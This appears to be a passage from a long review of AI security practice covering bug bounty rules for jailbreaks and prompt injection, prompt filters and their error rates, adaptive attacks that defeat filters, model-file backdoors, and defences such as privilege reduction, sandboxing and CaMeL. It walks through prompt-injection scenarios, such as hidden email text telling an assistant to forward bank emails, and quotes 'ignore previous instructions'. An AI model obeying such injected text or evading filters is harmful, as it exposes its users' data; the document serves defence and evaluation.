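The table shows that companies almost always accept flaws defined by their result, such as access to someone else's data. They are less consistent about flaws defined by the method of attack, and often reject those defined by what the model says. Piao and colleagues take this as support for the view that the mechanism matters less than the damage. On this view, if customer data leaks, the company should pay whether the cause was SQL injection or prompt injection.

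The most common reason companies gave for excluding AI flaws was that they had no demonstrable effect on security, followed by the claim that the model was behaving as expected. Others said that they couldn't reproduce the flaws reliably or that the risk was low. Only two, including OpenAI, said that they couldn't fix the flaws directly. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The vendors' premise that developers can't patch AI weaknesses therefore influences what companies pay for, but the lack of a clear victim appears to matter more.

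Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI flaws in only 33 bounties. Twenty used the same reward scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaws.

### What the labs pay for

Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and the rules at the largest labs have since become clearer. Google opened an AI bug bounty in October 2025, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In March, OpenAI announced a public bounty for AI safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026), and Quinn gives its top reward. OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of harm. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the company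 raised the rates of its separate bounty for security flaws in November.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on a wide range of requests. OpenAI has run a similar, temporary programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it with the other programmes.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Main limits |
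|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The top reward is for exceptional findings; other critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Mainly harmful actions by agents and leaks of private data | $7,500 | Prompt injection must work at least half the time; no jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to five questions | $25,000 | One model in one product, for about three months; by application |
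| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | $20,000 | No jailbreaks or other problems with content alone |

Google's exclusion of prompt injection, reported by SecurityWeek, applies only to some cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them. An injected instruction that makes Google's AI change a victim's account can earn the finder the top reward, but one that only makes the AI say something it shouldn't earns nothing. The same policy could therefore count as including or excluding prompt injection, which is another reason to treat Piao and colleagues' 71% with caution.

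AI bug bounty programmes pay for jailbreaks mainly when they could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has more than doubled its top reward since 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. Someone who gets a model to write insults or reproduce song lyrics will normally earn nothing. This is a reasonable way to limit spending, since such jailbreaks are numerous and do little harm, but a low number of paid jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

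OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time is harder to defend. An attack that succeeds one time in ten wouldn't meet it, although it could do a lot of damage if someone sent it to enough inboxes. The forum post calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes rules under which OpenAI will consider less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

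OpenAI needs some reproducibility requirement, because its staff have to reproduce an attack before they can act on it. A researcher could meet that need by reporting the attack's success rate over a fixed number of attempts. Ten successes in 100, for example, would be good evidence of a real weakness.

### Who has a reason to look

Researchers who can find both AI flaws and conventional security flaws have a financial reason to look for the conventional ones. When OpenAI announced its safety bounty, the top reward in its security bounty was $100,000, more than 13 times the top reward in the safety bounty. Top rewards are only a rough guide to which work pays better, because few people earn them and some AI flaws may take less effort to find.

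Actual payments show a similar pattern, though the figures are incomplete. The forum post reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six flaws since July 2025, well before the public launch, and that the average reward over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's products may have been hard to attack, few researchers may have tried, or the company may have judged reports strictly. According to the post, the first explanation is the most likely, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about rejected reports for outsiders to tell.

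Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports of AI flaws and earned over $400,000. By October, Google's total payments for AI flaws had reached just over $430,000, according to SecurityWeek. If both figures cover the same kinds of payments, nearly all the money came from that event. Researchers seem to have found many more AI flaws worth paying for when Google invited them to an event than when it only published its rules. An event about cloud services two months later produced 130 reports and paid researchers $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report, compared with roughly $5,700 at the AI event.

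On HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in 2025 and valid reports of AI flaws overall rose 210%, according to figures cited by NVISO. Some of that growth probably comes from companies starting to accept such reports, rather than from an increase in flaws.

More reports also mean more work for the people who check them. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said that many were invalid. Those reports concerned ordinary software. A bounty that accepted every jailbreak could attract even more submissions, because anyone who can type a prompt can attempt one.

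Some flaws fall outside every bounty because no company is clearly responsible for them. Suppose a job applicant discovers that a hidden line in a CV can mislead a recruiter's AI system. The recruiter bought the system from a software company, which built it on a model rented from a lab. OpenAI's and Google's bounties cover their own products, and Anthropic's covers only biological jailbreaks, so the applicant would probably have to report the flaw to the software company. That company may have no policy for handling such reports, and it can't retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either pass relevant reports on to the lab or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

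### Who learns about a flaw

When React's developers fixed their critical bug, they publicly listed the affected versions so that everyone who used the software could update. Participants in Anthropic's bounty, by contrast, may not publish a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy makes some sense here because a published jailbreak may work on other models, whose developers could need a long time to respond. But it can also keep those developers from learning about the attack and working on a fix.

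Sinha and colleagues recommend longer deadlines before publication when a flaw is hard to fix, and coordination among more of the companies it affects. Such coordination is difficult at present. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by labs, public bodies and others. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms, because the recipients don't routinely share reports.

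Longpre and colleagues have built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and public bodies. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and with CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon that has long coordinated the disclosure of conventional flaws. Sinha and colleagues had cited an earlier paper led by Longpre as an argument for separate AI disclosure centres, but the new form connects existing organisations. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including jailbreaks and harmful output, though each company still decides which reports to pay for.

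## Filters that screen prompts and outputs

The software company that built the recruiter's CV-scoring system can add a filter, also sold as a guardrail or an AI firewall, to check each CV before it reaches the model. If the filter recognises the hidden line as an attack, it blocks the CV. A buyer needs to know how many attacks the filter misses and how many honest candidates' CVs it blocks.

### Where a filter sits

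The hospital's agent that answers patients' emails can have filters at three points. An input filter checks an email before the model receives it, a retrieval filter checks any documents the system fetches for the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it goes out. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test plan from a laboratory that evaluates security products, covers all three.

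Some filters run outside the customer's systems. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe LLM prompts with Firewall for AI* describes one that runs on Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, so customers don't have to change their applications. A filter there can screen what users type into a chatbot, but it may miss a malicious email that an agent retrieves by another route.

Agents also do much of their work between the first input and the final output. According to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai post, developers train most filters on an agent's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. Mozilla.ai's tests found critical gaps in protecting function calls, which are the model's requests to use a tool. In the hospital, the harmful step would be a function call for another patient's appointment.

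Some output checks are simple. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the other digits, so a filter can use a short calculation to distinguish card numbers from most other long numbers. Hostile instructions have no such format, so a filter for prompt injection has to classify text by its meaning.

### How a filter turns text into a score

Many filters are classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories. A typical one works in four steps.

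1. It splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one.
2. Layers of calculation adjust each list according to the surrounding tokens, so "ignore" has a different effect in "ignore previous instructions" than in "don't ignore your symptoms". They end with one list of numbers for the whole text.
3. The classifier multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z.
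4. It converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.

The developer trains the classifier on texts labelled as hostile or harmless, adjusting its parameters until hostile texts get high scores and harmless ones low scores. The filter's behaviour is therefore learned, like that of the model it protects, and attackers can search for text it misjudges. Some companies skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful.

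The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks every prompt whose score falls on the attack side of it. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection* documentation describes a scale from 1 to 99, where low scores mean a likely attack. Prompts below 20 strongly resemble known attacks, and those from 20 to 49 have some features of one. A customer who blocks everything below 50 will stop more attacks than one who blocks only below 20, but will also block more legitimate prompts. Cloudflare provides a score rather than a yes or no because some prompts are ambiguous, such as a creative writing request that looks like an attack. Vassilev's question about bank encryption, which could come from a student or a thief, would get the same score whoever asked it.

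Filters differ widely in whether they tend to block safe text or miss unsafe text. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that the ShieldGemma filters and LlamaGuard-2 blocked safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. PolyGuard-8B was more balanced on prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and blocking 9.11% of the safe ones.

### Comparison with a web application firewall

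A web application firewall involves the same trade-off, even though it relies mainly on fixed, written rules, which SecureIQLab's plan contrasts with the "probabilistic analysis" in AI security products. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) found that ModSecurity, a widely used web firewall, missed 109 of 901 SQL injection inputs, a detection rate of 87.9%. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), ModSecurity caught 113 of 117 attacks on web applications but also flagged 15 of 75 harmless requests.

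Many AI filters stop known attacks about as well as web application firewalls do, but they have less protection behind them. A website that uses parameterised queries doesn't need ModSecurity to stop SQL injection, and Vercel's firewall rules for the React bug only had to work until customers installed the patch. When an AI filter misses a prompt injection, the model may follow it, and no coming patch will make the filter unnecessary.

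As part of their third premise, vendors claim that conventional tools cannot block attacks on models. Direct tests of web firewalls against prompt injection are hard to find, and SecureIQLab excludes firewalls that have no logic specific to language models. The closest evidence is from *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), which tested a filter that searches for fixed patterns of text. The filter blocked about 10% of 60 attack prompts and 2% of 300 reworded versions. This supports the premise, but the experiment did not test a commercial firewall with rules that its vendor keeps up to date.

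David C likewise warns against relying on blocking known phrases, which attackers can reword. Rojas-Carulla (2025), in *What the AI Past Teaches Us About the Future of AI Security*, makes a similar argument for Lakera, which sells a filter. Engineers once tried to recognise cats in photographs with handwritten rules about ears and tails, but the rules failed on cats in the dark or at odd angles. Models that learned from examples did far better, and Rojas-Carulla expects the same in AI security.

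Even so, the two kinds of product are closely related. Cloudflare introduced its AI filter as "an advanced Web Application Firewall" for applications that use language models.

### Why most blocked prompts can be harmless

Suppose a company's chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. The filter stops 99 attacks, but it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate prompts. Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked prompts, or about 1%, are attacks.

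In general, if a share b of prompts are attacks, and the filter catches a share t of attacks and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the hostile share of what it blocks is

t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

When attacks are rare, f matters much more than t. Raising the detection rate in the example from 99% to 100% would stop one more attack, while halving the rate of wrong blocks would spare about 5,000 legitimate prompts. The operator can reduce wrong blocks by choosing a more lenient threshold, but the filter will then miss more attacks. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two show how an imaginary filter might perform at more lenient settings.

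| Threshold | Attacks caught | Legitimate prompts wrongly blocked | Blocked prompts that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 1% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 8% |
| Lenient | 70 of 100 | 100 (0.01%) | 41% |

Moving the filter from strict to medium lets through nine more attacks but avoids blocking about 9,000 legitimate prompts. The change is worth making if one successful attack harms the company less than wrongly blocking about 1,000 prompts. That is probably true of a chatbot that gives out recipes, but probably not of an agent that can transfer money.

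Published figures can hide the problem because attacks make up a much larger share of test sets than of ordinary traffic. Alice, which tests models for AI labs, published a 2025 benchmark of six filters on more than 28,000 prompts and ranked its own first. Of the prompts Alice's filter flagged, 89% were attacks. Alice's other figures, including a false-positive rate of 5.4%, imply that the filter caught about 83% of attacks and that about a third of the test prompts were attacks. With the same error rates on the million prompts in the example, it would block about 83 attacks and 54,000 legitimate prompts, so only about one in 650 blocked prompts would be an attack.

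Filters also wrongly block some users more often than others. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters on several AI platforms and found that they often misclassified requests to review code as attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gave filters harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. A filter called Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own filter flagged none.

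Security staff are especially likely to have legitimate requests blocked. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse the records of a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says this delayed the response to the break-in, and advises companies to measure how often models refuse legitimate security work. These guardrails belonged to the model providers, but a filter that a company buys can also block legitimate work.

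### What independent tests have measured

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters. The paper measures detection, wrong blocks, delay and cost together, since a filter that does well on one can be unusable because of another. The systems include specialised filters and general-purpose models told to look for harmful text. The table gives some of the systems with the highest detection rates for each task.

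| Task | System | Detected | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Delay per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard, specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $129 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b, general-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $64 |
| Harmful responses | GPT-5.2, general-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $950 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard, specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
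| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard, specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard, specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $19 |

Cost is a minor issue for most of these systems. Qwen3Guard's cost falls to about $4 per million prompts when it processes many at once. Delay matters more for agents. Checking every step of a 50-step task adds about 10 seconds with PIGuard and nearly a minute with GPT-5.2.

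Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests. These were innocent requests written in the form of a jailbreak, which Waibl and colleagues count as harmless because they judge what the user wants to know. Few customers write this way, so the figure doesn't predict how many the filter would block, and a company might be happy to block those who do. But it shows that the filter reacts mainly to the form of a prompt. Each of the five specialised detectors wrongly flagged more than 25% of these prompts on average. Their median was 50.4%, against 14.2% for general-purpose models. GPT-5.4, for example, caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts.

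No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2% of prompt injection attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, because Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harmful content, and an injected instruction to approve a CV isn't harmful in itself. Of the two specialised filters, Lakera Guard at its default threshold caught 3.5 percentage points more attacks than PIGuard but wrongly flagged about 48 times as many harmless prompts. A more lenient threshold might bring its results closer to PIGuard's, so a fair comparison would set both filters to wrongly flag harmless prompts at the same rate.

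Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in its test, but by the 3/n rule its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the filter would again block 9,999 legitimate prompts for every 99 attacks. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake, and those prompts would have to resemble the buyer's own traffic.

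Waibl and colleagues did not test real traffic, agents, attacks that unfold over several messages, or attacks that a program refines against a particular target. Their detection rates therefore apply to known kinds of attack. Even among those, one well-known way of disguising a request got past 17 of 19 systems more than half the time.

### Why fixed test sets flatter filters

Most filter tests use a fixed set of prompts. As Schulhoff points out, people usually wrote these prompts to attack a model, not the filter under test. The attackers had no reason to disguise them from that filter and no chance to try again when it blocked them. Many of the prompts have also been public for years, so a vendor may have trained its filter on them or on close copies.

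A vendor can improve its results further by choosing a new threshold for each test set. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* notes that two products can report the same score even if only one of the vendors did this. A customer has to choose a threshold before knowing what the filter will receive. Constellation Network sells a competing filter and used a single threshold for it across 16 public benchmarks.

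Test sets can favour a filter by accident too. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system. The researchers suspected it was recognising the style of the test prompts, because a modified Mistral model had written some of them. When they had another model rephrase those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores didn't change much.

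F5, which sells network and application security, commissioned SecureIQLab to test its filter. F5 reports that the filter blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attack prompts, or 98.36%. It doesn't report with these results how often the filter blocked legitimate prompts, and a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%. SecureIQLab's test plan includes a check for such errors. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) acknowledges that the industry lacks "broadly accepted, rigorous standards" for judging whether such products work.

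### Attackers who adapt to the filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences changed the instructions to the model, some retrained the model, some filtered its inputs or outputs, and some used a hidden test to check whether a text had misled it.

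In every attack, the attacker proposed a batch of attempts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the most promising ones to write the next batch. The team used three kinds of program to do this and also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, it chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, attacks on one model trained to resist prompt injection succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time in an adaptive one. The percentages for different defences aren't directly comparable, because the team generally tested each on the benchmark its developers had used.

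Four of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In Waibl and colleagues' fixed test, PIGuard missed only 7.9% of prompt injections. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues let the attacker keep revising the attack and counted it as a success only if it passed the filter and the model followed it. But a buyer who saw only the fixed test would badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

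The conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. The program attacking the filters could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, whereas a real product may reveal only that it blocked something. The team also gave its attackers ample computing power, because it wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The human contestants had less information but still produced 123 successful prompt injections under the strictest filter setting. On a set of scenarios that both people and a program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

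Many of the successful attack texts did not look hostile, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much more legitimate text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but an attacker can keep searching for a text that passes both.

These results support David C's warning to buyers, on behalf of the National Cyber Security Centre, about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. David C suggests looking instead for suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk. Some advertising does not meet this standard. On its *Firewall for AI* page, Akamai promises to "detect and block prompt injections", without saying how many. F5 says its filter keeps boundaries intact "regardless of how sophisticated the attack", but a count of blocked prompts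 cannot show this.

### What vendors say in reply

A vendor can accept all this and still argue that an imperfect filter is worth buying because it makes attacks harder, it produces useful logs, and the vendor can update it quickly. Few security products stop every attacker, and web firewalls miss attacks too.

The evidence is mixed on whether filters make attacks take more effort or money. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attackers, such as people who copy a jailbreak from a website. Schulhoff reports that contestants took a little longer to get past filters but did not give up. But the contestants had come to break the filters, and a criminal with easier targets might move on. The strongest evidence for filters comes from the labs, since Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5 in its browser test. But labs usually build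 such safeguards around their own models and don't sell them separately, so that result is weak evidence about the products on the market. A better test of a commercial filter would measure how many attempts, and how much money, an attacker needs to succeed once with the filter and without it.

The case for logs is stronger. David C recommends recording a model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. Meiri (2026), writing for Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that attackers increasingly probe a system's limits before they attack. Even Schulhoff, who thinks filters don't work, considers monitoring useful.

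Logs can also make a filter's false alarms manageable. Suppose the million prompts in the earlier example come from 50,000 users who send 20 each, and five users send all 100 attacks. If the filter's mistakes are independent, only about two innocent users will have four or more prompts blocked, while all five attackers almost certainly will. An alert at a user's fourth block would flag about seven people, five of them hostile, even though only 1% of the individual blocks were correct.

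In practice, a filter's mistakes cluster, so a programmer who asks for code reviews all day could easily reach four blocks. The method also works poorly when each attack arrives in an email from a different address. A company can log prompts and tool use without buying a filter, so the filter adds only its scores.

Filters are quicker to update than large models. A vendor can retrain a small classifier without waiting for an AI lab to release a new model, and an update to a filter on the vendor's network can protect every customer at once. Rojas-Carulla argues that learned filters can also recognise variations they have never seen, but gives no measurements. Nasr and colleagues found that the defences that relied on training against known attacks failed against new ones, which is a reason for caution about that claim. Quick updates probably shorten the time that a widely copied attack keeps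 working. They help less against someone who writes a new attack for each target, since the vendor can't learn from an attack that nobody has noticed.

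## Conventional controls applied to AI: file scanning, permissions and isolation

If a filter misses the hidden line in a CV, the model may follow it, but the model can still do only what the rest of the system allows. Conventional security has long-established methods for setting such limits and for checking software before it runs. Several of these methods work even though none can detect whether a text is hostile.

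### Scanning model files

Companies that run a model on their own computers often download it from a site such as Hugging Face. The download consists mostly of parameters, but some file formats can also carry instructions. The best known is pickle, a common way of saving data from Python programs. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore publish a working model whose file also starts a password-stealing program as soon as someone loads it. This is the unsafe deserialisation that appears so often in GitHub's advisories. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of scanners for model files, points out that Python's documentation warns about this risk.

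Vendors scan these files much as antivirus software scans programs. One free tool, Fickling, translates a pickle file's steps into readable form, and another, ModelScan, looks for unsafe calls. Neither has to load the model. Cisco offers similar checks for models and MCP servers that its customers download. Scanning requires little knowledge of AI because the attack is ordinary code.

The scanners also make ordinary mistakes. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face, which runs several scanners on its files. One of these, Picklescan, reported every file as "not a pickle", although one was a malicious pickle. When the researchers renamed that file, Picklescan flagged it with the extension .pkl or .pt but not with .json or .keras, so its detection depended on the extension. A scanner from the company JFrog identified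 the malicious pickle and distinguished some malicious models from harmless ones, although some of its explanations didn't match the files.

Scans like these cannot detect harmful behaviour that a model has learned. Suppose an attacker trains a CV-scoring model to give top marks to any CV that contains a certain phrase. The model file has no extra code, only slightly different numbers. Cisco lists backdoors among the flaws that static testing of AI components can find, and a scan may find one made of code. Finding a learned backdoor usually requires running the model on many inputs, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to try it.

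Safer file formats remove much of the need to scan. SafeTensors stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains nothing to run. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, has a restricted loading mode meant to stop files from running code. Like parameterised queries, both measures remove the flaw instead of trying to recognise attacks.

Many developers have not fully switched from pickle to a safer format. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face were still rising. Collections that offered a model in both pickle and a safer format had 1.70 billion downloads a month, though some of those users probably loaded the safer version. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file next to the new one. A company that only rents a model from an AI lab loads no model files, so it has little use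 for a scanner of this kind.

### Inventories and identities

A security team can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. For ordinary software, many companies keep a bill of materials, which lists the third-party components in each program. Cisco reports that organisations are starting to keep an AI version, which also covers models and datasets. It sells a product that finds these automatically in a customer's cloud accounts. When CISA lists another exploited flaw in Langflow, a company with a good inventory can quickly identify which of its teams use Langflow.

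The inventory is more useful if it also records what each agent reads and which tools it has. An agent that reads email from strangers and can also open customer records deserves attention before an agent that can do only one of these.

Each agent should also have its own account. If it uses its owner's account, the logs don't show which of the two took an action, and disabling the account to stop the agent locks out the owner too.

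Even with its own account, an agent can have too much power for too long. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes this problem with a Microsoft agent that helps keep cloud services running. Having people review the agent's actions makes it safer but less independent, while giving it standing credentials, which work at all times, lets it act alone but increases the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it. In the hospital, such software could give the appointment agent a credential that opens one patient's records and expires after a few minutes.

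Security teams have managed accounts and credentials this way for decades, so the access controls that many breached organisations told IBM they lacked are mostly conventional security work they had not finished.

### An assistant that reads a stranger's email

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but companies also give better agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. If training makes successful attacks a tenth as frequent but new permissions make each one twenty times as damaging, the expected damage doubles. Permissions and isolation limit the damage each attack can do.

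Suppose a stranger emails the owner of a small company with a question about a product. The message also contains hidden instructions for the owner's AI assistant to find emails from the company's bank, forward them to the stranger, and then delete the stranger's message. The owner then asks the assistant to summarise the day's email.

If the assistant can do everything its owner can, and the model follows the hidden text, the stranger gets the bank's emails and the owner may never find out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which the assistant writes to a coworker in the owner's name and asks them to approve a sensitive action.

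David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger can't search a user's mailbox, send mail from the user's account or delete the user's messages, so an email assistant should lose the tools for doing these things before it opens a stranger's email. Instructions hidden in the email may still mislead the model, but it can no longer carry them out.

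The assistant must also open the stranger's email without any confidential mail in its context. If it has already read the bank's emails, hidden text in the stranger's email could get it to put a web link containing the account details in its summary, and the stranger would receive those details if the owner clicked the link. The rule also prevents some useful work, such as answering a customer's question from earlier emails, because the assistant would have to read a stranger's text, search the mailbox and send the result.

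Isolation limits the damage that a program written by the assistant can do. Suppose the stranger attaches a spreadsheet, and the assistant writes a short program to add up the figures. The company can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the spreadsheet and has no passwords or network connection. If hidden text in the spreadsheet gets the assistant to write a malicious program instead, there are no passwords or other files in the sandbox for it to steal. But if the assistant still has its email tools outside the sandbox, it can use them to forward the bank's emails.

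| What the hidden text asks for | Full access | Stranger's privileges | Full access, with code in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the bank's emails | Possible | Blocked | Possible |
| Delete messages | Possible | Blocked | Possible |
| Run a program that steals files from the owner's computer | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Give the owner a false summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

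The owner could also keep all the tools available and approve each email before the assistant sends it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant owner would stop many attacks this way. But an attacker can have the assistant hide data in an outgoing email as invisible characters, and tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an assistant read untrusted text and use powerful tools in the same task. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools.

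Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. In simplified form, the planning model would write a program like this:

```
message = get_latest_email()
bob = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=bob, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
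```

CaMeL then handles the request in five steps.

1. The planning model writes the whole program from the owner's request and a description of the tools, before the system fetches any email.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which must answer with an email address.
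4. The interpreter tags that address to record that it came from the email. These tags, called capabilities, can also record who may see a piece of data.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address isn't one of them, the interpreter can ask the owner to approve it.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step that searches the mailbox, because the program is already written. But it can still get the reading model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against that, and CaMeL adds the tags and policies to deal with it.

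CaMeL thus protects an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database. The system decides on the actions before the untrusted text arrives, and the text can only supply values. Software keeps instructions and data apart by giving them to different models. The method draws more on conventional security than on AI. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, traces the idea of following data through a program back to research from the 1970s.

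Schulhoff originally criticised CaMeL for merely picking permissions in advance, which would mean that an assistant needing to read and send email got both permissions and hidden text could misuse them. On 10 February 2026, Schulhoff added a note calling this a "mischaracterization" and saying that the attack doesn't work against the original CaMeL. In Schulhoff's example, a user asks an assistant to forward any operational emails to their chief of staff. A CaMeL program would fix the chief of staff as the recipient from the start, so hidden text could at most affect which emails the reading model classed as operational.

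### CaMeL's security and its cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, with attacks planted in the data that agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL had to be adapted to the paper's test setup, and its own developers might have got better results.

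Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as they do with filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten defences against attacks that a model rewrote over six rounds, given only how often each version worked. The filter PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

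Two other systems in that test, Progent and ROPE, reduced the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request, and ROPE allows sensitive actions only with values that trace back to the user. They may suit a company that can't accept CaMeL's drop in completed tasks, although rewritten attacks still succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini. Ma, Li and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because several of them also developed ROPE.

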